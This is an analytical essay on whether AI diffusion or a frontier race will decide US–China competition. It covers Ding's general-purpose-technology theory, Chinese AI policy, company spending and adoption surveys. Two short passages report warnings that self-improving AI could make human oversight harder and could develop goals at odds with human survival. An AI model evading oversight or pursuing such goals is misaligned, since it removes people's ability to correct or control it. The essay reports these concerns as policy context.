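If diffusion decides who gains, the results can take a long time to appear. The economic historian Paul David measured the delay for electricity in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s. In 1899, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and 3 percent of homes had electric light. Electrification did not noticeably raise productivity growth in manufacturing until the early 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened. The delay is about fifty years if measured from the generator, which Wellisz (2024), in *Tomorrow's Electricity*, dates to 1871.

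Much of the delay came from how factories were built. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Many owners who switched to electricity replaced the engine with a big electric motor and kept the shaft and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else.

The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. They could also put up lighter, single-storey buildings, which no longer had to support heavy shafts. But few owners would demolish a working factory to get these benefits, so many waited for the old one to wear out. They also needed engineers who knew how to design the new plants and cheap power from electric utilities.

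Schneider quotes the historian Elting Morison, who said ironworkers were slow to switch to steel because the new process threatened not only their equipment but also the customs and ranks on which their security depended. Ding answers that a general-purpose technology has to overcome this kind of resistance in almost every industry.

A company that gives its staff a chatbot but keeps all its old forms and approvals is much like a factory owner who installed electric motors but kept the old drive belts. It will see some benefit, but most of the gain depends on reorganising the work.

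### Can anyone use the theory in time?

Five scholars reviewed Ding's book for the journal Asia Policy in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), and Ding replied. Drezner found the history persuasive but doubted that it could guide anyone. He argued that people recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. If green technology turned out to have wider uses than AI, a country that had built its institutions around AI would have prepared for the wrong revolution.

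Ding replied that researchers can spot such technologies early, though imperfectly. One method is to find the patents that use a technology's vocabulary and count how many different fields they come from. As a simpler comparison, he told China Leadership Monitor that AI is changing the electric car industry, for example by predicting when parts will need maintenance, but electric cars are not changing AI.

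Drezner's point is now a fairly weak objection to calling AI a general-purpose technology, since people already use AI for mathematics, programming, cyber defence and much else. It is a stronger criticism of the historical evidence, because Ding already knew which countries had won when he chose which technologies to study, and a historian with a different theory might have chosen others. Ding's prediction that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI is a fairer test, because he made it before the outcome was known.

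Drezner also pointed out that if the benefits take decades to arrive, a country may lose its lead long before anyone notices. Few politicians will spend money on something that brings benefits thirty years later. Ding answered that some do, citing the training programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidises American chipmaking. He added that his job was to find out how technology affects the rise and fall of great powers, and that it was up to policymakers to apply the answer.

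Drezner's last complaint was that the theory ignores politics. People who lose out from a new technology may block it. Ding conceded that this needs more work and suggested one political obstacle. Broad engineering training helps many people a little, whereas support for a single industry helps a few companies a lot, so those companies have more reason to lobby. That may explain why governments neglect training, but it does not explain why some neglect it less than others. Ding thinks decentralised systems may respond better when industry needs new skills.

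Wei and Solingen wanted to know which institutions work. Without an answer, Ding's theory risks being circular, because we could call a country's training good because technology spread there, and then say the technology spread because the training was good. Ding's statistical test avoids this by measuring training separately from adoption. But he admitted that he could not specify the right institutions, which had changed from evening lectures in the first industrial revolution to computer science degrees in the third. Governments that accept his theory would still have to guess which institutions suit AI, which might be more computer science degrees, or short courses for nurses and accountants.

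They also asked what happens when a country depends on foreign platforms and standards, a question Ding's reply did not address. Such dependence matters more for AI than it did for machine tools. A nineteenth-century manufacturer who had bought an American lathe could keep using it whatever happened between the two governments, whereas a firm that rents a model in the cloud could lose access to it. Sharma and Goswami conclude that training people to use technology works best when trade is open, and that India should also do frontier research because trade is becoming less open. They see no reason why a country should have to choose between the two.

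### Was Japan simply too small?

Kang thinks Japan failed to overtake the United States simply because it had too few people. He writes that it had 130 million people in the 1990s to America's 350 million, so its income per person would have had to be about three times the American level for its economy to be as large. China has four times as many people as the United States, so it needs only a quarter of the American income per person.

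Kang's figure for the US population is too high. The United States had about 250 million people in 1990, so Japan had roughly half as many, as Ding says. But Japan would still have needed twice the American income per person to match the total size of the American economy, and hardly anybody expected that.

Ding answers that power depends on both the size and the efficiency of an economy. He cites a measure by the political scientist Michael Beckley, which multiplies a country's GDP by its GDP per person. A China with four times the population of the United States and a quarter of its GDP per person would have the same GDP but only a quarter of the power score. To match the American score, it would need half the American GDP per person, and its economy would then be twice as large as the American one.

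He adds that Japan came closer to catching up with the United States than China has. In the early 1990s, Japan's GDP per person peaked at about 85 percent of the American level and its total GDP at 71 percent. China's total GDP is now about 65 percent of America's, and its efficiency gap is wider than Japan's was. The two Japanese figures cannot come from the same measure. Japan had about half of America's population, so with 85 percent of America's GDP per person, its total GDP would have been only about 43 percent of America's. The 71 percent figure probably uses market exchange rates from a time when the yen was very strong, and the 85 percent figure probably adjusts for price differences.

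The conclusion depends on the measure. If we adjust both the size of each economy and its income per person for price differences between countries, Japan's score peaked at about 0.36, with an economy 42.5% the size of the American one and 85% of the income per person. China's economy is about a third larger than the American one, with about a third of the income per person, which gives a score of about 0.44. By this version of Ding's measure, China is already a slightly stronger challenger than Japan ever was.

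Kang is therefore right that size matters a great deal, and that China could rival the United States without spreading technology as well as the United States does. But his argument and Ding's can both be true, because Kang's is about how much productivity a country needs and Ding's is about how a country gets it. Kang also thinks complacency and a failure to reform explain Japan's case better than differences in diffusion do. Yet a reluctance to reform may be one reason Japanese firms made poor use of computers.

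### A theory of long-run growth

Ding claims less than some people who cite him. He told ECIPE (2025), a think tank in Brussels, that his book does not try to explain everything behind Britain's rise. It asks how technology helped Britain become the leader in productivity, if technology was what drove its rise. He cares about productivity because he thinks countries can convert economic strength into military strength and prestige, but this conversion takes time. (He makes a separate argument about armed forces.)

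Wars can interrupt a process that takes decades. Schneider suggested that a country expecting to lose a long economic contest may be tempted to start a war while it still has a chance, and Ding agreed.

The same limit applies to the argument about superintelligence. No earlier technology could improve itself, so we cannot infer from the history of steam engines and computers whether recursive self-improvement would let one country dominate the others within a few years. If it did, long-run growth rates would hardly matter. Ding's evidence counts more strongly against a milder claim, that the country with the best AI companies will become the richest because of their profits. People made a similar prediction about Japan in the 1980s.

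### Will AI spread faster?

Nobody needs to build a power station or lay a cable to start using a chatbot, because billions of people already have phones and internet connections. Teddy Collins, who formerly worked at DeepMind and the White House, put this argument to Ding in Schneider's interview. Copying software costs almost nothing, and a few companies supply most of the world's software. If a few experts at those companies can improve a product that everyone already uses, a country may not need engineers in every town.

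Ding conceded that his expectation of several decades might be out of date. He proposed measuring how long a technology takes to go from use by 1 percent of firms in an early-adopting industry to use by 50 percent of firms in the median industry. By measures like this, he said, newer technologies have spread slightly faster than older ones, but still over decades. He also cited a 2018 US Census Bureau survey in which fewer than 3 percent of firms used machine learning. That survey came before ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence of how quickly today's much more capable and easier-to-use systems will spread.

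AI can spread quickly where conditions are good, as it has in programming. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) estimates that AI wrote 29 percent of the Python functions that American developers published online, only a few years after the first AI coding assistants appeared. Electric motors took much longer to reach a similar share of factory power.

But the study also estimates that AI raised developers' output by only 3.6 percent. Experienced developers benefited, while those early in their careers saw no significant gain. This fits Ding's view that it takes skilled people to get much out of a new technology. The study covers code written before the powerful agents of 2026, so the effect is probably larger now.

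Agents might also break the pattern more fundamentally. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI could drive its own diffusion by replacing workers. An electric motor could not redesign the factory around it, but an AI agent can study a company's old software, write new programs to work with it and explain them to the staff. Ding thinks a country needs many engineers to do this work. If agents do most of it, a country with weak technical education could adopt AI almost as fast as one with excellent universities.

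Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that adoption will still be slow. They distinguish between improving AI models, building useful products with them and getting people to change how they work. The last step can go only as fast as people and institutions change, however good the models are. They expect adoption to be especially slow where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms.

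They also warn against confusing the number of users with the amount of use. In a 2024 survey they cite, about 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. These numbers are old, but the distinction is still useful. Seow, a historian of technology, similarly asks of Ding's work who decides what counts as successful adoption.

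An agent that is good at programming does not remove every delay. It may connect a hospital's records to a new diagnostic system in a day, but the hospital still has to decide who is responsible for the system's mistakes, and a regulator may have to approve the system. The public may also turn against AI. Ding points to nuclear power, whose spread was badly set back after a few accidents, and thinks sensible regulation could help AI spread by preventing a similar setback.

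Suppose, for illustration, that electricity's forty-year delay consisted of 15 years spent building power stations and lines, 10 years of engineering work and 15 years of waiting for firms to reorganise. If AI needs no new network and agents cut the engineering work to one year, the delay would be 16 years, 15 of them spent on reorganisation. A country's labour laws, regulators and managers would then matter more than the number of engineers it trained. The delay would fall to a year or two only if AI also sped up reorganisation. Competition could help, because new firms can organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older ones.

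Faster diffusion would also make a frontier lead matter more. If one country takes 40 years to adopt a technology and another takes 50, a six-month frontier lead hardly matters next to the ten-year difference. If they take four years and five, the difference is a year, still longer than the frontier lead. But if AI agents cut adoption to eight months and ten, the difference is only two months, a third of the frontier lead. The historical case for putting diffusion first is therefore strongest if AI spreads slowly, and would be weakest if AI became good enough to do the work of adoption itself.

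## Which race are the United States and China each running?

A common summary is that America builds AI and China deploys it. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes China as obsessed with state control and adoption, and America as obsessed with developing superior AI faster. This roughly matches Beijing's stated policy and where American money goes, but some Chinese laboratories say they are pursuing AGI, and the American government also asks for adoption and exports.

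### What Beijing has asked for

In August 2025 China's cabinet, the State Council, told ministries and provinces to bring AI into six fields: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance and global cooperation. This policy is known as "AI Plus". The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) also targets a "penetration rate" for new-generation smart devices and AI agents of above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030.

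Many people misreport these targets. VandeHei, for example, writes that China aims to integrate AI across 90 percent of the economy. The State Council's figure covers only devices and agents, and the document does not specify what it is a percentage of. Its examples of smart devices include cars, phones, home appliances and wearables. If officials count the people who own one, China could reach 90 percent largely because people replace their old phones, even if no factory changes how it works. The targets show the direction Beijing wants to take but are a poor measure of its progress. A later manufacturing plan, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*, is somewhat more concrete. It calls for 1,000 "benchmark enterprises", according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

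AI Plus also calls for better AI chips, research into new model architectures and progress on "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters. A country that only wanted to use existing models would not need all of this. But the document never mentions AGI or superintelligence, as Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* points out.

China's 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted in March 2026 and running to 2030, does mention something like AGI. One clause encourages researchers to explore development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The plan mentions AI 52 times, compared with six in the previous plan, according to Martin Chorzempa in *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a DigiChina forum of China specialists. Most of these mentions concern computing power, data and the expansion of AI Plus.

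Translators disagree about that term. The state news agency Xinhua used "artificial general intelligence" in *China to advance smart economy, promote digital, intelligent development* (2026). Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, prefers "general-purpose AI", which sounds more like a system with many uses than one that matches a human mind. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls the plan the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. But a commenter in the online discussion *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* wrote that the Chinese term had been in the country's AI plans since 2017.

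The plan gives general AI only half a sentence in about 140 pages, which matters more than the translation. Costigan notes that the government's 2026 work report, which sets priorities for the year, leaves the subject out. Costigan concludes that Beijing treats general AI as a worthwhile long-term goal for researchers without staking the country's future on it.

### Is Beijing trying to build AGI?

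Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April 2026 that China's AI industry as a whole concentrates on making models cheaper to run, getting people to use them, and putting AI into physical machines, rather than racing for AGI (Chan, 2026, *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D*). He said Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology in manufacturing, healthcare, education and government services. Robotics is a key target of a new $138 billion state venture capital fund, and local governments have helped set up laboratories where people operate robots to produce training data.

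Chan also pointed to the difference in spending. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each.

Transformer adds that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a state-led AGI project would need. China's computing power is unusually scattered. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told DigiChina that local governments had built data centres to meet official targets, often without checking whether anyone needed them. The Five-Year Plan includes a national network to fix this by sending work to underused data centres. The network helps thousands of ordinary users, but a frontier training run usually needs its chips close together.

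There is good evidence on the other side, but most of it concerns companies. Tang Jie, a founder of Z.ai (Zhipu), told employees in July 2026 that the company would put AGI research ahead of short-term commercialisation (TechNode, *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research*, 2026). One of its four priorities is "fully self-training" AI. Two days earlier the company had sold new shares worth HK$31.4 billion, about US$4 billion, and it planned to spend it all by the end of 2027 (字母榜, *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”*, 2026). In November Tang called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warned that it would make human oversight harder (Li, *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, 2026).

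Other Chinese researchers are interested in the same idea. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) describes "The Last AI Built by Humans", a report by people at leading universities and technology companies. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said publicly that he hopes to create AGI, and the company was raising at least $12 billion in October, according to Peng's *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (2026).

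This weakens one of Transformer's arguments, that Chinese laboratories talk about AGI but invest only a fraction of what Western ones do. Transformer compared the roughly $2 billion that Zhipu had ever raised with Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI. Zhipu has since raised twice its earlier total in one sale. But the gap is still enormous. DeepSeek's $12 billion would cover about a week of the four American companies' planned spending.

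The Communist Party has also begun to discuss the idea behind the frontier race. In November its theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cautions that some readers may take this as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. The warning shows that an authoritative Party outlet takes runaway self-improvement seriously, but not that the Party wants to cause it. A government that believed the warning might prefer to slow its laboratories down.

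### Could there be a secret project?

A secret Chinese project would not appear in a Five-Year Plan, so published documents cannot rule one out. In 2017, Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete with it. Transformer, citing the New Yorker, reports that one official later concluded this was just a sales pitch.

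Beijing could probably hide a training run as large as GPT-5's, because it would need only about 1 percent of China's AI chips. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used for GPT-5, about 19,000 Nvidia H100s could repeat its training in 100 days. Feith's figures imply that China had the equivalent of about two million H100s at the end of 2025.

But GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and a project meant to overtake the best American laboratories would need much bigger training runs, plus chips for experiments. If it needed thirty times as much compute, it would tie up almost 30 percent of China's 2025 total for more than three months, at a time when Chinese companies were already short of chips. Those companies would notice, and so would colleagues of the researchers who stopped publishing. It is therefore plausible that China has a hidden project to study AGI or copy last year's models,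 but much less plausible that it has one in the lead.

China's use of AI in the physical world could also be a way of pursuing AGI without seeming to. Some prominent Chinese scientists think AGI has to learn by acting in the physical world, including Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. A CSET paper on Wuhan argues that exposing AI to real-world problems supports China's progress towards general AI. If these scientists are right, a warehouse robot is both an example of diffusion and an experiment in AGI. But if the shortest route is a language model that can do AI research, as Americans racing to build AGI expect, the robot contributes very little to the frontier race.

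### Would China race if it had the chips?

China could be emphasizing the use of AI by choice or because it is short of chips. The reason matters for export controls. If China is choosing to focus on use, selling it more chips would mostly speed up adoption, but if the shortage is the reason, China would put those chips into a frontier race.

Beijing already favoured applications before the United States began restricting China's access to advanced AI chips in October 2022. In 2015 it launched "Internet Plus", a programme similar to AI Plus, to spread internet technology through industry, and its 2017 AI plan aimed to use AI across the economy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told Transformer that AI Plus fits how the Party imagined the technology six years earlier. China's population has also shrunk for four years in a row, which gives the government a reason to want robots whether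 or not AGI is possible.

Beijing's restrictions on buying Nvidia's H200 chip also suggest that China is not racing to build AGI first. A government that expected AGI within two or three years, and thought AGI would decide everything, would have told its laboratories to buy as many of the chips as they could. Officials may instead have expected a long contest and wanted chips that nobody could cut off. Chan says that China does have a "Manhattan Project-like program", but that it is for making semiconductors. Those would be useful in either race.

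For the laboratories, necessity explains more. Chan told the committee that the laboratories work so hard on efficiency "largely out of necessity", because they have fewer chips and less capital than their American competitors. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that diffusion suits China's strengths, which include a strong industrial base, plenty of data from particular sectors and many mid-level engineers. Her explanation combines choice and necessity, since a shortage of chips gives China more reason to build on its industrial strengths.

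If Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot had plenty of chips, they would almost certainly train larger models. They would still have much less money than American companies, so they would not catch up immediately. There is little sign that the Chinese state would pay for a crash programme, but private companies could start a frontier race without one, as they did in America. Sullivan and Feldman's question about whether China is racing therefore has different answers for its government and its laboratories, and more chips could change what the laboratories do even if Beijing's policy stayed the same.

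### What Washington says and what companies buy

The American government is less focused on the frontier than is often said. The *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 begins by declaring a race for global dominance, but much of it is about using AI. It calls for faster government purchasing of AI, especially by the Pentagon, and for exports of American technology. It also argues that slow adoption by large organisations, not necessarily a lack of good models, is holding back the benefits of AI. Its measures to help developers include removing regulations and speeding up data-centre permits.

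Chorzempa finds "striking similarities" between this plan and China's. Both governments want to develop AI and spread it faster, and both favour open-source models despite the safety risks. He sees the main difference in the role of the state. Washington mostly tries to remove obstacles, while Beijing also organises the supply of chips, computing power and data.

American policy has also moved between the two races. According to Transformer, important officials under President Biden came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly and give its first owner lasting dominance, so they tried to slow China down by restricting its access to chips. Several of Trump's officials rejected that premise. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction" and said events had effectively proved it wrong. If AGI is not the finish line, it makes more sense to measure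 success by how much of the world uses American technology.

Spending plans seem to support a different answer. By October 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend as much as $740 billion that year, up from the $650 billion that Chan cited, according to figures in Fortune. Most of the money is for chips, the buildings that house them and the equipment to power and cool them. Chan describes data centres that draw a gigawatt of power and contain hundreds of thousands of AI chips.

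But only part of this spending goes to the frontier race. Amazon's total includes warehouses, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent much of their computing power to other companies. The same chip can train a model one week and answer customers' questions the next, so the companies' accounts do not show how much they spend on each.

The best evidence comes from individual laboratories. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, but only about $2 billion of that on running models for users. Most of the rest paid for research and experiments, and a fairly small part paid for the final training of the models it released. These figures are two years old, and many more people now use AI agents, which need far more compute than a short chat. OpenAI's spending is also a poor guide to that of a cloud company such as Amazon.

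Even an exact breakdown between training and running models would not separate the frontier race from the diffusion race. Laboratories run their existing models to write code, carry out experiments and produce training data for the next ones. An accountant could reasonably record this work as running a model, although its purpose is to advance the frontier. The share spent on running models therefore overstates the share that serves customers.

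To give a sense of scale, the table divides $740 billion using different hypothetical shares and compares the frontier part with Alibaba's average of about $18 billion a year.

| Share that goes to frontier research and training | Amount | Compared with all of Alibaba's yearly AI investment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $74 billion | 4 times |
| 30 percent | $222 billion | 12 times |
| 50 percent | $370 billion | 21 times |

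Four companies are bound to outspend one, and other Chinese companies invest too. But American companies probably put far more into the frontier than Chinese ones on any plausible split. They also spend heavily on serving customers. If 70 percent of the money did that, the United States would be putting over $500 billion a year into the computing power that diffusion needs. "America builds" is accurate as long as it includes building the capacity to deploy. (Whether American firms make good use of that capacity is a separate question.)

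The two countries are more alike than the slogan implies. Both governments talk a lot about using AI, and both countries have laboratories that want to build AGI. The American laboratories have far more money and chips.

### Who gains from the race story?

Transformer argues that technology companies promoted the idea of an AI race with China because it served their interests. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. When California considered requiring safety tests for powerful models in 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website that warned the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on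 the *AI Action Plan* and used it to support every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

However, Anthropic uses the race to argue for tighter chip controls, while Nvidia uses it to argue for selling more chips. A story that can support opposite policies is probably a poor guide to policy, but the companies' disagreement also makes it harder to explain the story as one industry's lobbying campaign. Transformer accepts that some advocates are sincere. It also discloses that its own main funder supported two of the research organisations that influenced Biden's approach.

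A company's stake in a claim is a reason to check it, and the several claims in the race story should be checked separately. China is certainly competing with the United States in AI, and its best models are only months behind. There is much less support for the claim that Beijing is racing to build AGI. The clearest example of a company promoting that claim is from 2017, when Altman made it to officials who then found little evidence for it.

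The reply to Transformer is that China could reach AGI soon after the United States without aiming for it, if Chinese laboratories can keep copying American advances within months. Anyone who thinks AGI would be decisive therefore has reason to worry, whatever goals the Five-Year Plan sets.

Transformer also warns that talk of an AI race could become self-fulfilling. At a Shanghai conference in July 2025, a Chinese participant said that the opening line of the *AI Action Plan* had made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules. This is one person's account, but the mechanism is plausible. Officials in Beijing who hear that America expects to dominate the world through AI have a reason to fund their own frontier laboratories, and Americans can then cite that funding as proof they were right.

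### Signs of a change of course

In July 2026 Xi Jinping promised to promote Chinese open-source models and help other countries develop AI. At about the same time, Chinese regulators were reportedly discussing whether to restrict foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to *China wants the world to use its AI* (Tan, 2026). Restrictions would suggest that Beijing had begun to treat frontier models as strategic assets, but they could also have a narrower purpose, such as keeping hacking tools away from criminals.

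| What to watch | What it would suggest | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing gathers chips and researchers in one project | A state-led frontier race | No public sign; the Five-Year Plan calls for feasibility studies of very large clusters |
| AGI appears in China's yearly work report with money attached | AGI has become a near-term goal | Absent from the 2026 report |
| Beijing lets laboratories buy foreign chips freely | Speed now matters more than self-reliance | Companies needed approval to buy the H200 |
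| Chinese laboratories stop publishing their best models | Frontier ability matters more than wide use | Moonshot and Z.ai still publish weights; Alibaba keeps some models closed |
| Washington pays for a central AGI project | The frontier race has become government policy | Private companies still lead |
| American companies cut training while still expanding services | A move towards diffusion | Total spending plans rose during 2026; the split is unknown |
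| Both governments accept limits on training that each can check | Both are slowing the frontier race | Trump announced "joint guardrails" with Xi in November, with few details |

These signs are more reliable when they require a government to give up something it wants. A speech commits a government to little, and a very large computing cluster could serve hundreds of millions of users as easily as train one model. But if Beijing allowed unlimited purchases of Nvidia chips, it would reduce sales for Huawei, which it has spent years trying to build up. If Washington took chips away from paying customers to train a single model, American companies would lose revenue and foreign customers might turn to Chinese suppliers. Either government would probably accept such losses only if it had come to believe that reaching the frontier first mattered more than wide use.

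## Which country is adopting AI faster at home?

Depending on the survey, China is well ahead of the United States in using AI, level with it, or far behind. The surveys disagree mostly because they count different things. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as an AI user, and so does a programmer who works with AI agents all day. An insurer that has bought AI software for one department counts as an adopter. These counts don't measure how much more a country produces by using AI, which matters most for the argument about diffusion.

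Even within one country, the adoption rate depends on the measure, as American figures for late 2026 show. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 percent of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it every day. About a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026).

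### Three surveys with three different answers

*Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites three comparisons. In July 2024, the software company SAS and Coleman Parkes Research found that 83 percent of Chinese organisations were using generative AI, against 65 percent of American ones. In a March 2025 McKinsey survey, the figures were 56 percent for Greater China and 57 percent for North America. In November 2025, Microsoft estimated that 15.4 percent of working-age people in China used AI, against 26.3 percent in the United States.

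The SAS survey also found American organisations slightly ahead in fully implementing generative AI. An organisation can say it is "using" the technology when one team is trying it out, so China may have had more organisations starting to use it but fewer that had fully implemented it. The survey is more than two years old.

CSIS describes McKinsey's 56 and 57 percent as shares of organisations, but they seem to be shares of respondents. In Greater China, 25 percent of respondents regularly used AI for work and another 31 percent used it both at work and in private, which adds up to 56 percent. In North America, the figures were 15 and 42 percent, which add up to 57 percent. McKinsey therefore probably found that respondents in the two regions were about equally likely to use AI at work, which is weak evidence of how many firms had adopted it.

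Survey results also depend heavily on which firms answer. *The Emerging AI 'Révolution Tranquille' in America* (Malik, 2025) compares two surveys. McKinsey found that 78 percent of organisations used AI in at least one function in 2024, while the Census Bureau found that about 7 percent of American firms used it in spring 2025. Of McKinsey's respondents, 42 percent worked for companies with revenues above $500 million, but the Census Bureau surveys firms of all sizes. The Bureau also asked more narrowly whether a firm had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks.

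When large firms are the ones using AI, the share of firms that have adopted it can be much smaller than the share of workers they employ. In a hypothetical economy, ten firms have 1,000 workers each, 990 firms have five workers each, and only the ten large firms use AI. Only 1 percent of firms have adopted AI, but they employ about two-thirds of all workers.

The Census Bureau later broadened its question to cover any business function, so the rise from 7 percent to a quarter overstates how fast American firms have adopted AI.

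The closest Chinese figure comes from the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), the country's official source of internet statistics. More than 30 percent of larger Chinese manufacturers had adopted AI by June 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China’s AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* (2026). That is higher than the American figure of a quarter, but it covers only manufacturers above an official threshold, usually 20 million yuan (about $3 million) in annual sales. The American figure includes five-person building firms and hairdressers. If the Census Bureau counted only manufacturers of that size, the American share might be higher or lower than China's.

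### What Microsoft can see of China

Microsoft regularly updates its comparison of AI adoption and uses the same method for every country. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 31.3 percent of working-age people in the United States used AI, compared with 16.4 percent in China. The American share rose to 33.0 percent in the second quarter, according to 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The United States remained 21st in the world, and the stall in the trade publication MediaPost's headline, *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026), applies only to that ranking.

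On these figures, the United States is ahead and is adopting AI faster. Between the first half of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, its share rose by five percentage points and China's by one. China's share in early 2026 was still well below the American share at least nine months earlier. If AI use in general followed the same pattern, China's adoption lag would be at least nine months longer than America's. Slow Chinese adoption would then add to the American frontier lead, and the worry that China could overtake the United States by using AI faster would be misplaced.

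But Microsoft's data for China are partly incomplete, as Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring AI Diffusion*. Their estimate starts with data from Windows computers, which show how many users visit any of a list of AI services. They scale this up by the share of people who have a computer or tablet, then add an estimate for phones, assuming that people split their AI use between phones and computers as they split the rest of their internet use. In countries where few users agree to share data, they mix the result with the world average.

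The list of services includes DeepSeek, Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen. It leaves out Tencent's Yuanbao, Moonshot's Kimi and ByteDance's Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in China, so someone who uses only Doubao does not count as an AI user.

Misra and colleagues also give two figures for China in 2025. Their table lists 15.4 percent, but elsewhere they write that the share more than doubled, from 8 percent to 20 percent, after DeepSeek released a model in January. The 15.4 percent figure probably averages months before and after that release. The 20 percent figure would put the American lead in mid-2025 at about five points instead of eleven. Microsoft's later figures for China are back around 16 percent. Interest may have faded, or people may have moved from DeepSeek to services Microsoft does not count.

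CNNIC counted more than 700 million users of generative AI in China by the end of June 2026, or over half the population, according to People's Daily's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). Microsoft's figure of 16.4 percent implies only about 160 million users.

Age cannot explain a difference this large. Microsoft counts only people aged 15 to 64, and about 420 million people in China are younger or older than that. Even if all of them used AI, CNNIC's total would leave about 280 million users of working age, or 29 percent of that age group. Either Microsoft is missing many Chinese users or CNNIC includes many people who hardly ever use AI, and probably both.

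Microsoft's figures therefore cannot support the claim that Chinese adoption has nearly stopped growing. CNNIC found that use of AI assistants and productivity tools had more than doubled in a year, according to Yicai Global. CNNIC, an official Chinese body, has reasons to report success, and Microsoft has reasons to encourage Americans to use more AI. But anyone can check that Microsoft's figures leave out some services, and the omission makes China look worse.

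Microsoft's measure also misses some AI use in both countries. It covers only certain AI websites and apps, not AI built into office software or company systems, according to Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026). For example, it does not count a factory's use of AI to spot faulty parts.

### Shares and headcounts

China can have far more AI users than the United States even if a smaller share of its people use AI. CSIS calculates from Microsoft's 2025 estimates that 57.9 million working-age Americans and 150.4 million working-age Chinese used AI, a ratio of 2.6 to 1 in China's favor. The shares for early 2026 imply about 69 million American and 160 million Chinese users, or 2.3 to 1. China has about 4.4 times as many working-age people, so it has more users whenever its rate of use is above roughly 23 percent of the American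 rate.

| Measure | United States | China | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations using generative AI (SAS, 2024) | 65% | 83% | China |
| Respondents using AI at work (McKinsey, 2025) | 57% in North America | 56% in Greater China | Neither |
| Working-age people using AI (Microsoft, early 2026) | 31.3% | 16.4% | United States |
| Number of working-age users implied by those shares | 69 million | 160 million | China |
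| Industrial robots in operation (2024) | 393,700 | 2,027,200 | China |

Whether the number of users or their share of the population matters more depends on what a country wants from AI. Suppose each user produces an extra $1,000 a year thanks to AI. China's economy would gain $160 billion and America's $69 billion. But that is about $160 for each working-age person in China and $310 for each in the United States, so American productivity would rise more in dollar terms. A company that wants user feedback to improve its next model would care about the number of users. The share is a better guide to how well a country spreads technology, because a country can have more users just by having more people.

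Even the share of people who use AI partly reflects a country's mix of jobs, since chatbots are more useful to an accountant than to a farmer. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 141 countries an exposure score, based on how much of the work in its mix of occupations AI could speed up. The scores range from 0.14 for Burundi to 0.37 for Luxembourg. In Microsoft's data, the share of people using AI was typically 19 percentage points higher in a country whose score was 0.10 higher.

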